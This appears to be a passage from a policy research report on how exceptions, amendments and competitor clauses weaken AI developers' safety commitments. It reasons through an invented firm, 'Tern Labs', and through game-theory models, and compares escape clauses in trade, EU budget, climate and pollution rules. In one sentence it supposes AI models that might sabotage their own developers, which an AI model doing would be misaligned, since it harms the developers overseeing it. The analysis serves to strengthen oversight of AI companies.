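The ways a company can avoid a safety commitment differ greatly in how often they are available. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ever used its clause for lowering safeguards because of a careless rival. Companies have used others. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it, and OpenAI read a condition into its misalignment requirement after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A company can amend its policy whenever its board can meet, so what matters for that option is how burdensome it is to use.

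A single exception can release a developer from a whole commitment, but many release it from only part of one. A company that gives vaccine laboratories an unfiltered model, for example, must still filter the model for everyone else. Commitments can also overlap. To keep training a Critical model without adequate safeguards, OpenAI would need exceptions to both its commitment to halt and its separate commitment to protect models during development. Developers also don't always use the exceptions they have, as OpenAI's voluntary halts in 2026 suggest.

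Some exceptions are more likely to be used under pressure. Clauses that let a developer lower its requirements are designed for this, since they apply only when a rival acts recklessly. Exceptions that rest on judgement use wording that is always vague, such as "sufficiently minimize", but staff have more reason to read it generously just before a launch. Access for trusted users has little to do with competition. Public attention can also discourage a company from using an exception. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it would have been embarrassing for OpenAI to rely on a loophole.

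Commitments generally matter most under pressure, because a promise changes what a developer does only when the developer would otherwise have done something else, and that is more likely when a rival is close. But danger doesn't always come from competition between developers. OpenAI's July incident, for example, began in a test environment. A policy is also useful in calm periods, when staff build filters and rehearse for a pause.

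The argument fits some exceptions well and others poorly. Their combined damage depends on how often they overlap, what a company gives up by using them, and when they apply.

### Four exits from one promise

Suppose that Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier, has promised to keep a filter on its model, with four exceptions. Each exception applies in 20% of the cases in which Tern might want to remove the filter. All figures about Tern are illustrative.

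If the exits open independently, with probabilities p1, p2, ..., pn, the chance that the commitment binds is (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn). Tern's policy has four exits, each with a 20% chance of opening, so its commitment has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of binding. With any one of these exits alone, the chance would be 80%, so a reader who judges them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

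Each of the four exceptions applies 20% of the time. If they all apply in the same circumstances, for example whenever Tern's rival Gull releases a dangerous model without a filter, the promise binds 80% of the time, however many exceptions there are. If no two ever apply at once, the promise binds only 20% of the time.

| Number of exits, each open 20% of the time | Always open together | Independent | Never open together |
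|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 20% |

Readers therefore learn fairly little by counting a policy's exceptions. Two companies could have the same four exceptions, yet one company's promises could bind 80% of the time and the other's 20%.

Overlapping commitments have the opposite effect. If Tern makes two promises that cover the same danger, and each independently binds 41% of the time, at least one binds about 65% of the time. This is a good reason to keep duties that look redundant.

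### The cheapest exit sets the price

A policy may allow an exception that is too expensive to use. Suppose keeping the filter would cost Tern $5 million in delayed sales. Using its competitor clause would cost $8 million, because staff would have to test Gull's model, announce the change and defend it. Amending the policy would cost $3 million, mostly from bad press. Reading an unclear test result generously would cost $1 million in extra paperwork.

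If Tern cares only about money, it reads the test generously and saves $4 million. Critics might persuade it to tighten the competitor clause until using that clause costs $16 million, but this changes nothing because Tern was never going to use the clause. If they instead get an outside laboratory to judge the test, so that a generous reading costs $10 million, Tern amends the policy for $3 million. Tern keeps the filter only if every available way to avoid it costs more than $5 million.

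Tern's board can amend the policy at any time, so Tern never has to pay more than $3 million to get out of a promise in it. If a developer can easily amend its policy, no clause can bind it much more tightly than the amendment procedure does.

Real policies contain similar pairs of strict and easy ways to make an exception. OpenAI may be able to avoid its four conditions for openly lowering safeguards if its advisers consider rivals as part of their ordinary judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve a Risk Report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust unless an argument from marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't define "major", so staff could avoid the stricter procedure by presenting the argument as one consideration among several.

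The strict conditions would start to matter if someone removed the easier ways around them, and they give critics a standard to quote. But a company that advertises them as a safeguard should also explain why it couldn't reach the same result more easily.

### When the promise gives way

Suppose Tern's promise applies to 100 of its decisions. Ninety are calm, and the promise binds in 95% of them. Ten are made under heavy competitive pressure, and the promise binds in only 30%. On average, it binds in 85.5 calm decisions and 3 pressured ones, or 88.5% overall. Tern could truthfully report that it had kept its promise almost nine times in ten.

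That average obscures the 30%, and it is the wrong average to use if the pressured decisions are more dangerous. If each puts ten times as much at stake as a calm decision, the promise covers only about 61% of what is at stake.

Auditors could easily miss this. If they picked ten of the 100 decisions at random, they would have a one-in-three chance of picking no pressured decisions. They would do better to look at the weeks before major launches, though that sample would be less representative of Tern's overall conduct.

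### Ten small increases

Exceptions in different companies' policies also combine. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an earlier paper for GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with safety policies and found that at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the references are implicit. Amazon, for example, compares its models with existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

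Suppose each developer may release a model if the release raises the current level of risk by no more than 5%. The level starts at 100. The first release takes it to 105, and the second developer measures its 5% from there. After ten releases, each within its developer's limit, the level is about 163, and the tenth release alone has added almost 8 points.

A fixed baseline prevents this. If each developer has to compare what an attacker could do with its model to what the same attacker could do in 2023, the second release shows an increase of about 10% and fails the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) defines a "pre-AI" baseline as one that leaves out modern AI systems and a "post-AI" baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in specifying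 which one they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) raises the related concern that if baselines shift, the absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone noticing.

Seemingly harmless wording can introduce a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety policies especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If "existing tools" includes rivals' latest models, the baseline rises as those models improve, and it becomes easier for a new model to count as only a similar alternative. Williams and colleagues report that the Forum has warned of "risk creep".

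The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out another weakness of limits on each release, which is that a developer can add the same risk in smaller steps. Tern's 5% limit prevents it from releasing a model that raises the risk by 20%, but allows four successive releases that each raise it by 4.7%, which compound to about the same increase. The post suggests limiting how fast a developer may add risk, which its author had not seen anyone propose.

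A fixed baseline works less well for dangers that don't overlap. If ten companies each run a model that might sabotage its own developer, and each model adds 5 points to an original risk level of 100, total risk rises by 50% although no single model adds more than 5%. To prevent that, somebody would have to limit the industry's total risk, which no company controls.

Counting only the risk each developer adds can also make all of them look nearly blameless. A reader who replied to *marginal risk is bs* disputed the idea that each developer's marginal risk is the total divided by the number of developers. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Without one of them, it is still 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, far less than a third of the total, and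 this figure shrinks as its rivals become more dangerous.

Both leading policies mix fixed and moving baselines. Their biological thresholds use fixed baselines, and OpenAI also measures the speed of AI research against its staff's work in 2024. A careless rival doesn't change whether a model counts as dangerous under these thresholds, but it can still affect how much protection the developer thinks it should provide. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the marginal risk is small. This would at least let readers notice the rise from 100 to 163, though it wouldn't stop it.

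Comparing a new product with existing ones can keep safety from declining. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the existing state of the art. With marginal risk in AI, however, a developer may compare itself with its most careless rival.

### Staying ahead of a careless rival

The same slow decline can happen to the safeguards themselves. Suppose Tern's and Gull's safeguards both score 60 out of 100, and each company may let its score fall 5% below the other's on the grounds that such a small change adds little risk. Tern drops to 57, then Gull drops to about 54, and after ten such moves the lower score is about 36.

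OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer stops this. If Tern is at 80 and Gull is at 60, Tern can drop only to 61. Gull can't use the clause because it is already less protective than Tern. If both companies follow the rule and know each other's scores, using the clause never reduces the lowest score in the industry. That score can still fall if a company without such a rule lowers its safeguards.

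*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. Two developers that each promised to be more protective than the other would have the same problem. This contradiction is helpful because the two developers can't both use each other as the excuse for weakening their safeguards. However, this depends on a single agreed measure of protection. If Tern has the better filter and Gull guards its weights better, each could claim to be more protective.

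It also depends on the companies judging each other correctly. Suppose Gull's real score is 60, but Tern puts it at 40 because part of Gull's protection is monitoring that outsiders can't see. Tern drops from 80 to 41. Gull measures Tern's new score correctly and may now drop from 60 to 42. Tern's one mistake has led the lowest score to fall from 60 to 41, even though both companies believe they have followed the rule.

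Williams and colleagues point out that a developer may also overestimate a competitor's model because it relies on press releases, which can exaggerate, or on tests that aren't comparable. Even a company's own model is hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold for its stricter safeguards.

If Tern wrongly expects Gull to release a dangerous model without a filter, it may weaken its own filter to be ready. Gull, which had planned to use a filter, sees this and drops the plan. Tern's forecast then comes true partly because Tern acted on it. OpenAI's requirement for confirmation guards against this.

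Such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. If six companies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a rival badly enough to lower their safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 47%. Others may then lower theirs in response. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could trigger many companies' exceptions at once, and that standards could also decline gradually through small increases that nobody notices. They don't document a case in which either has happened.

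### Waiting for the others to go first

Raising clauses create a different problem. If Tern and Gull each promise to adopt a high standard once the other has, they may wait for each other.

Economists call a situation like this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not to cooperate alone. The table gives made-up payoffs, with Tern's first and Gull's second.

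| | Gull adopts the high standard | Gull keeps the low standard |
|---|---|---|
| Tern adopts the high standard | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Tern keeps the low standard | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

There are two stable outcomes. If both companies have the high standard, each gets 4, and a company that dropped it would get 3. If both have the low standard, each gets 2, and a company that raised it alone would get 0. Both prefer the first outcome, but if they start with the low standard, neither can get there alone.

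If q is the chance that Gull adopts the high standard, Tern's expected payoff is 4q from adopting it and 3q + 2(1 − q) from keeping the low one. Adopting is better only if q is more than two-thirds. That threshold is hard to meet when there are several rivals and one careless company spoils the result for everybody. With four rivals, each 90% likely to adopt the standard independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 66%, just short of two-thirds.

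A raising clause protects Tern from the worst outcome, in which it adopts the high standard alone and gets 0. But a rival with the same clause has the same reason to wait. Kalai and colleagues note that if two players each commit to match the other, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If Gull copied Anthropic's raising clauses, both companies could follow them and still never reach the high standard.

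Kalai and colleagues' solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on its conduct. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer but fights a tough one. Hiring a flexible lawyer is therefore safe, and if both spouses do so, cooperation follows automatically.

For AI developers, the equivalent would be a promise to adopt the high standard if every relevant rival has published the same promise. A company that published it alone would not have to adopt the high standard. Once all of them had published it, keeping the low standard would violate every company's policy. This condition would also be much easier to check than Anthropic's current one, because a reader can look up a rival's published text but can't easily assess its hidden safeguards.

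But a board could amend its promise the following week, unlike a flexible lawyer, who stays flexible throughout the case. Kalai and colleagues assume that commitments hold and that the other side's commitment device can respond to them. Their main theorem is that, with the right devices, two players can reach any feasible result that gives each at least what it could guarantee for itself. Some of those results are poor, so the players still have to agree on which devices to choose. Kalai and colleagues suggest that non-binding talks beforehand would help.

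Secrecy is another obstacle. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to players who have private information and can promise to reveal it only if the other side does too. For example, Tern could agree to show Gull its security tests if Gull shows its own. This would suit Anthropic's raising clauses, which depend on evidence that the company expects it will often lack.

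### Is the AI race an assurance game?

Researchers who model the AI race disagree about whether it has this structure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt but capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Tern would then want to keep racing even if it were certain Gull would stop.

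*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most useful answer because, in its model, how exceptions combine depends on how dangerous racing is. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, which are all they care about.

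When the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint isn't. When it is high, restraint is stable but racing at top speed in all circumstances isn't. In between, both are stable, as in the assurance game. This middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. The width of the range is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit, the wider the range in which two firms can end up racing although restraint would also have been stable.

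In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. Measured relative to current profits, each firm is worth 0.40 if both hold to the pace of safety research and about 0.345 if both race, so mutual restraint is worth 16% more. But suppose instead that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. The loss is small and the example is invented, but a firm that cares only about profit would still avoid it.

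Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when firms can hide a model until they release it. A longer delay before release lets a firm that breaks its restraint build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, if the risk has a ceiling below the upper boundary, restraint survives only when the delay is short enough. This is a problem for clauses that depend on rivals' unreleased models, and a good reason for companies to disclose capabilities they use only internally.

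Other models are less encouraging. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves forward 1 step by developing safely and 1.5 by developing unsafely, and the unsafe choice earns more in every round whatever the rival does. The only drawback comes at the end, when a company that took many risks may lose everything it earned. That loss falls on the company itself, so a rival's caution doesn't protect it and the companies have much less to gain from coordinating.

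*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe would hit both competitors but that the winner would take almost all of the prize. In this model, competitors always deploy too early from society's point of view, even if each takes full account of its own losses from a catastrophe, because the combined loss is twice as large. Verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side may try to break out, less stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It calculates how damaging uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for a moratorium to serve a state's own interest.

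Judging by the models, raising clauses are most likely to work when a disaster would hurt everyone, when the runner-up can still do well, and when companies can see what their rivals are building. The first condition may hold for the most serious risks. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so coming second seems survivable for now. Companies mostly can't see what their rivals are building, but they could change this condition more easily than the other two, by publishing more.

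### Overlap, reputation and abandonment

Defenders of the current policies could object that a figure like 41% is too low because real exits overlap. A rival's dangerous release might satisfy a lowering clause, make a generous judgement easier to defend and prompt an amendment at about the same time. If exits usually open together, the promise binds closer to 80% of the time, and a fourth exit weakens it only slightly more.

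The objection is reasonable about the average. But if competitive pressure makes the exits open together, the 20% of cases where the promise doesn't bind include most of the decisions made under pressure, and the promise may hardly ever bind in those decisions. Overlap also makes a policy harder to repair. If Tern has four independent exits, closing one raises the share of cases where its promise binds from 41% to 51%. If the exits all open together, closing one has no effect, and Tern has to close all four.

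Reputation may also make an otherwise cheap exit expensive. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that helps them win customers, partners and staff. Suppose Tern loses $6 million of goodwill whenever the public sees it back out of a promise. Amending the policy now costs $9 million instead of $3 million, which is more than the $5 million cost of keeping the filter. Reading a test generously still costs $1 million if nobody finds out. If there is an even chance that somebody does, the expected cost is $4 million, which is less than the cost of keeping the filter, so Tern still backs out.

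Concern for reputation therefore works best at deterring companies from getting out of a promise in ways outsiders can see, and it may push them towards ways outsiders can't. The anger at Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that openly dropping a promise harms a company's reputation, though Anthropic was willing to accept that harm.

The most serious objection is that a company may abandon a promise that has no exceptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a promise has a 50% chance of surviving a serious race and always binds the company while it lasts. If a promise with one exception has a 90% chance of surviving and binds the company 80% of the time while it lasts, it protects people 72% of the time. With four independent exceptions of the same kind and the same chance of survival, the figure is 37%. In this example, a promise with one exception protects people more often than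 a promise with none, but a promise with four protects them less often than either.

Anthropic's history partly supports the objection, since the company dropped its general promise to pause because it feared having to stop while others kept going. But that promise already had an exception, the old competitor clause, which didn't clearly cover the case that worried the company, in which Anthropic reached a dangerous threshold first and might have had to stop for years. An exception can help preserve a promise only if it covers the situation in which the developer would otherwise abandon it.

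## Escape clauses in trade, climate, budget and pollution rules

Governments were writing exceptions into their promises long before AI developers were. Trade agreements usually let a country raise its tariffs again when imports threaten an industry, and many budget rules let a government borrow more in a deep recession. In theory, such a clause can either make an agreement meaningless or save it from collapse, depending largely on what a government must give up to use it.

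### Why a costly exception can strengthen an agreement

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. Both do better if they keep the agreement than if both abandon it, but each would gain in the short run by raising its own barriers while the other kept its barriers low. They face this choice in every period, but the political pressure at home changes. A sudden fall in prices or a new foreign competitor can make an industry's demand for protection much stronger than expected. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now but can't predict the pressure on itself or the other in later periods.

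Suppose first that the agreement has no escape clause and that one violation ends cooperation for good. A government will keep its promise under any amount of pressure only if B < (P − N) × δ/(1 − δ). B is the most it could gain at once by breaking the promise, P is the average value to it of a period of cooperation, N is the average value of a period without cooperation, and δ is how much it values the next period relative to this one. If P − N is 1 and δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9, so the government will hold back when it could gain 2 by cheating but will break the agreement in any period when it could gain 12.

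An escape clause gives the government another option. It may raise its barriers for one period, pay a cost, and return to cooperation without retaliation. The table shows what the government would do at three different costs, with invented numbers and with future cooperation still worth 9. (In the full model, that value itself depends on how often the countries use the clause.)

| Cost of using the clause | Mild pressure (could gain 2) | Strong pressure (could gain 6) | Extreme pressure (could gain 12) |
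|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 4 | Keeps its promise | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 15 | Keeps its promise | Keeps its promise | Leaves the agreement |

At a cost of 1, the agreement never breaks down, but the government rarely does what it promised. At 15, the clause has no effect, because in an extreme year the government does better by leaving the agreement than by using the clause. The middle cost gives up some cooperation in strong years so that the agreement survives extreme ones. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical countries, bargaining before they know who will need the clause, would choose the cost that makes the agreement most valuable to them, as long as it isn't so high that a government would rather leave.

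A government pays without being forced because the other country will then treat the violation as temporary, and because refusing would end the cooperation it wants to keep. An international body only has to check that the payment was made and tell the other governments. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can later suspend.

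Economists have made a similar argument about monetary policy. A government can keep inflation low by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but such a banker may do too little in a severe recession. If the government can dismiss the banker but would suffer politically for it, it will want to do so only in extreme conditions. The banker knows this, so he or she follows the government's wishes in those conditions and can otherwise concentrate on inflation.

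Currencies also show how an escape clause can go wrong. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", which even economists couldn't define. According to Rosendorff and Milner, countries used this clause often and cooperated less as a result. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became stricter about rate changes, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. An exception can also help cause the emergency it is meant for. If traders expect a government to use its right to devalue, they sell the currency, and defending it may become so expensive that the government has to devalue.

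Two of the trade model's assumptions fit AI safety policies poorly. The first is that countries jointly set the penalty for using the escape clause, and the second is that each tolerates the other's use of the clause because it may need it too. An AI developer writes its own exceptions and sets its own penalty for using them, while the public carries much of the risk and gets no comparable exception in return. A developer in that position would probably set the penalty too low.

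The model also assumes that the harm from using the clause ends when the country returns to cooperation. This is roughly true of tariffs, though some firms may not recover. But a developer can't get an AI model's weights back after a theft. Arms control is a closer comparison here. Rosendorff and Milner note that several major arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no clause for temporary violations, though some let a country withdraw after giving notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade. Another likely reason is that even a brief violation can give one side a lasting advantage.

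### Trade: when a cheaper exit is available

Under world trade rules, governments can temporarily protect an industry in two main ways. One is the formal escape clause, which trade lawyers call a safeguard (unrelated to the safeguards on AI models). It allows emergency barriers against imports even when nobody claims they are unfair. The other is an antidumping duty, an extra tariff on foreign firms that sell their goods abroad at less than "fair value".

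Governments overwhelmingly choose antidumping measures over safeguards. *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown, 2002) compares the two for the last years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported figures from the WTO secretariat for the organisation's first decade. Both sets of figures count measures that governments imposed.

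| Period | Formal escape clause | Antidumping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1994 | 18 | More than 700 | About 39 to 1 |
| January 1995 to June 2005 | 68 | 1,729 | About 25 to 1 |

Governments have continued to use antidumping far more than the escape clause. The WTO's *Anti-dumping Measures by Reporting Member* lists 4,521 antidumping measures from 1995 to mid-2023. Its *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member* lists 424 escape clause investigations up to the end of 2023, many of which ended without any measure. Even if every investigation had led to protection, antidumping measures would outnumber safeguards by more than ten to one.

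One would expect this if governments look for the easiest way out of their commitments, as Tern Labs did when it read an unclear test generously. Under the old GATT rules, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate its trading partners or accept equivalent tariffs from them. It also had to show "serious" injury to its industry, a stricter standard than the "material" injury that antidumping law requires. It generally had to restrict imports from every country, including those it had no dispute with. Antidumping duties can target particular exporters, and they require no compensation because officially the exporter is at fault. This lets a government protect a struggling industry without admitting that the industry has become less competitive, which Bown calls "blame shifting".

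A government can even misuse antidumping duties with little penalty. Bown describes a dispute in which Switzerland complained about Australia's provisional duties on coated paper. Australia settled before the case reached a panel of judges by ending the duties and refunding the money it had collected. Such a refund doesn't punish the government for imposing the duties. Bown argues that when settlements like this are available, a government may prefer an antidumping duty, even a dubious one that is certain to cause a dispute, to honest use of the escape clause.

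To encourage use of the escape clause, the negotiators who created the WTO in 1995 removed the right to retaliate against an escape-clause measure during its first three years, provided that imports had risen in absolute terms. They also banned "voluntary" export restraints, under which an exporting country agreed, often under pressure, to sell less. Use of the escape clause then rose from about two measures a year to between six and seven. Antidumping roughly doubled over the same period, so the reform may have made the escape clause more attractive without making it governments' first choice. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reform, because the WTO also had more members than the GATT and more of them had antidumping laws.

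Governments can still turn to the formal clause in large numbers when the pressure is high enough. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, counts 21 investigations in the first part of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and a record 34 in 2002. That year, the United States put emergency tariffs on steel, and several other governments opened their own investigations, partly because they feared that steel shut out of America would be sold to them instead. Williams and colleagues worry about the same kind of chain reaction in AI, where one defector could trigger many companies' exceptions.

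The evidence suggests that antidumping has helped the trade system, at least by encouraging countries to join and to cut tariffs. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, find that countries able to use antidumping were significantly more likely to join the WTO, agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. They correct statistically for the possibility that countries with antidumping laws may have been keener on trade from the start, and for the fact that joining the WTO makes a country more likely to pass such a law.

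This is some of the best evidence that an exception can deepen a commitment, though corrections of this kind rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The evidence on using antidumping laws, rather than just having them, is more mixed, and frequent antidumping action may have slowed later tariff cuts in some countries.

Trade agreements outside the WTO that demand more of their members also tend to contain more exceptions. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) found this pattern across 587 agreements signed between 1945 and 2009, but did not test which caused which. Governments may accept deeper commitments because they can escape them, or deeper commitments may worry more industries, which then lobby for exceptions. The pattern was weaker among democracies, which tend to want flexibility even in shallow agreements.

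More importantly for AI, when governments added exceptions to a deep agreement, they usually attached conditions to their use, which Baccini and colleagues call "flexibility strings". For example, an agreement might limit the size or duration of an antidumping duty. The typical deep agreement therefore has many exceptions and many limits on them.

Governments rarely used the GATT's escape clause because it was more burdensome than the alternatives, such as antidumping duties, which they imposed by the hundred. OpenAI's lowering clause is also restricted, by four conditions. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to compensate anyone for the extra risk, and both have easier routes, such as a lenient judgement or an amendment. So the absence of any known use of either company's lowering clause is weak evidence of restraint.

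It is also hard to test whether having a way out of their commitments has led AI developers to promise more, as it seems to have done in trade. All the developers that METR examined can amend their policies, so there is no comparison group without that option.

### Budgets: who suspends the rule, and for how long

European Union countries have agreed to keep their annual deficits below 3% of national output and their public debt below 60%, or to bring them down if they are higher. Since 2011, the rules have included a general escape clause for a severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU. It lets governments depart from the required adjustments, provided this doesn't endanger their finances in the medium term, but no government can activate it alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed using the clause on 20 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and finance ministers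 agreed three days later.

Ending the suspension took much longer. The ministers had set no end date. A year later, the Commission decided that the main test for ending it would be whether economic output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. EU output did so around the end of 2021, but the clause stayed in force until the end of 2023. The Commission cited the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. These were real shocks and may well have justified more borrowing. But governments extended a suspension made for one emergency to cover another, so they never had to justify the second exception while the rules were in force.

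The EU tightened the procedure in 2024. The general clause now lasts one year at a time, and national governments must agree to any extension. A separate national clause lets one country ask for relief when exceptional circumstances outside its control strain its budget. The other governments decide on the request and must set a time limit.

In March 2025, the Commission invited all member countries to use the national clause for defence, with extra spending of up to 1.5% of output a year for four years. The Council, in which national governments vote, approved requests from fifteen countries that July. A four-year invitation to every member looks more like a change of policy than a response to separate national emergencies, though the limits on its size and length at least let outsiders see how much each country may borrow. France, Italy and Spain were not among the fifteen. They could also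 have used the clause, but the extra borrowing could have been expensive, because lenders care more about whether a country with high debt can repay than about whether the rules let it borrow.

Germany has a stricter national rule, the debt brake, which its parliament can lift in an emergency. In 2021, the government moved €60 billion of unused borrowing authority, meant for the pandemic, into a fund for climate and energy projects. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this down in November 2023, partly because the government had not shown a sufficient link between the emergency and the spending. The ruling shows how an outside court can stop a government from using an exception beyond its purpose.

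The court could not stop Germany from changing the rule itself. In March 2025, parliament amended the constitution, with the required two-thirds majority in both chambers, to exempt most defence spending from the debt brake. Amendment was the broadest way out of the rule here too, but it required support from parties outside the government, whereas Anthropic can amend its policy without outside approval.

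The time limit and the outside decision-maker mattered most in these cases. The clauses that let AI developers lower their safeguards have neither, though a time limit would be simple to add. For example, a lowered safeguard could return to its old level after 90 days unless the board approved an extension based on new evidence. Europe's experience suggests that the board would often find a reason to extend, but it would have to state a reason every three months and might eventually run out of convincing ones.

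### Climate: promises to do more if others do

In 2007, EU leaders promised to cut the bloc's greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, regardless of what other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU took this offer to the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. The offer was a raising clause, like those in Anthropic's current policy, with the 20% cut as a fixed minimum.

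The EU never declared the condition met. The summit produced voluntary pledges but no agreed way to compare them. The United States offered a cut of about 17% from its 2005 level, which was only about 4% from 1990, the EU's chosen starting point. Governments could also have compared costs or emissions per person, and each method would have favoured different countries. Because "comparable" had no agreed meaning, the EU could always find that others had done too little.

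Other countries had also attached conditions. Japan offered a 25% cut if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement with ambitious targets. Australia promised a 5% cut from 2000 levels unconditionally, and up to 25% if others did enough. These countries were partly waiting for one another, as Tern and Gull do under their raising clauses.

The EU's offer was also too small to give a country like the United States or China much reason to accept expensive cuts of its own. The extra ten points amounted to roughly 1% of the world's emissions at the time. A raising clause can persuade others only if they want what it offers. Anthropic's rivals would gain something from its stricter safeguards, since a disaster at Anthropic could harm them too, but they may gain more if Anthropic is delayed.

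Australia provides the closest example of a condition being declared met. In 2014, its Climate Change Authority, an independent adviser set up by law, concluded that the conditions for going beyond the 5% emissions target had been met. The government kept the 5% target anyway. The Authority could interpret the conditions but had no power to put the higher target into effect.

EU emissions in 2020 were about 31% below their 1990 level, so the EU passed its conditional target without ever adopting it. The pandemic accounts for part of the fall, but the result still suggests that the EU had overestimated how hard the higher target would be. Promising more unconditionally might have required less extra work than its leaders feared.

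Many developing countries now make conditional promises under the 2015 Paris Agreement. In 2022, Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions about 32% below their expected level on its own, and about 43% below with international support. Such conditions are reasonable for countries that can't afford the larger cut, but the agreement has no procedure for declaring the support sufficient, and many pledges don't name a sum. If a country misses its higher target, it can blame too little support while donors blame poor use of the money, and it's unclear whether either broke a promise.

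In all these cases, the outcome depended on who declared the condition met and by what measure. Anthropic's raising clauses have the same weakness as the EU's offer, because the company judges its rivals itself and has not named a measure that would settle whether the condition is met. The Australian case shows that an outside assessor would not be enough unless Anthropic also promised in advance to act on the assessor's finding.

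### Pollution: the hours that didn't count

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted factories and power plants from many of its emission limits while they were starting up, shutting down or malfunctioning. The EPA had sensible reasons for this. Some pollution controls work only once they are hot, so a plant may be unable to meet its normal limit in the first hours after it starts, and equipment breaks even at careful companies.

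A small share of a plant's hours can produce a large share of its pollution. Suppose a plant would emit 100 kilograms of a pollutant an hour without controls, and its equipment removes 98% of this. The plant emits 196 kilograms in 98 normal hours and 200 kilograms in two hours without the equipment. It meets its limit 98% of the time, but emits slightly more than half of its pollution during the two exempt hours.

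Plants that emitted hazardous pollutants such as mercury still had to keep their emissions as low as they reasonably could during these periods and write a plan for doing so. Between 2002 and 2006, the EPA made these plans harder for the public to obtain and eventually stopped requiring plants to follow them. The general duty to limit emissions remained, but outsiders had much less to check plants' compliance against.

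Environmental groups sued, and in 2008 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the exemption for hazardous pollutants (*Sierra Club v. EPA*). The Clean Air Act defines an emission standard as one that limits pollution on a "continuous" basis, and the court ruled largely on the ground that a standard with regular gaps doesn't meet this definition. It also held that a general duty to be careful could not fill the gaps, because the law required a specific standard.

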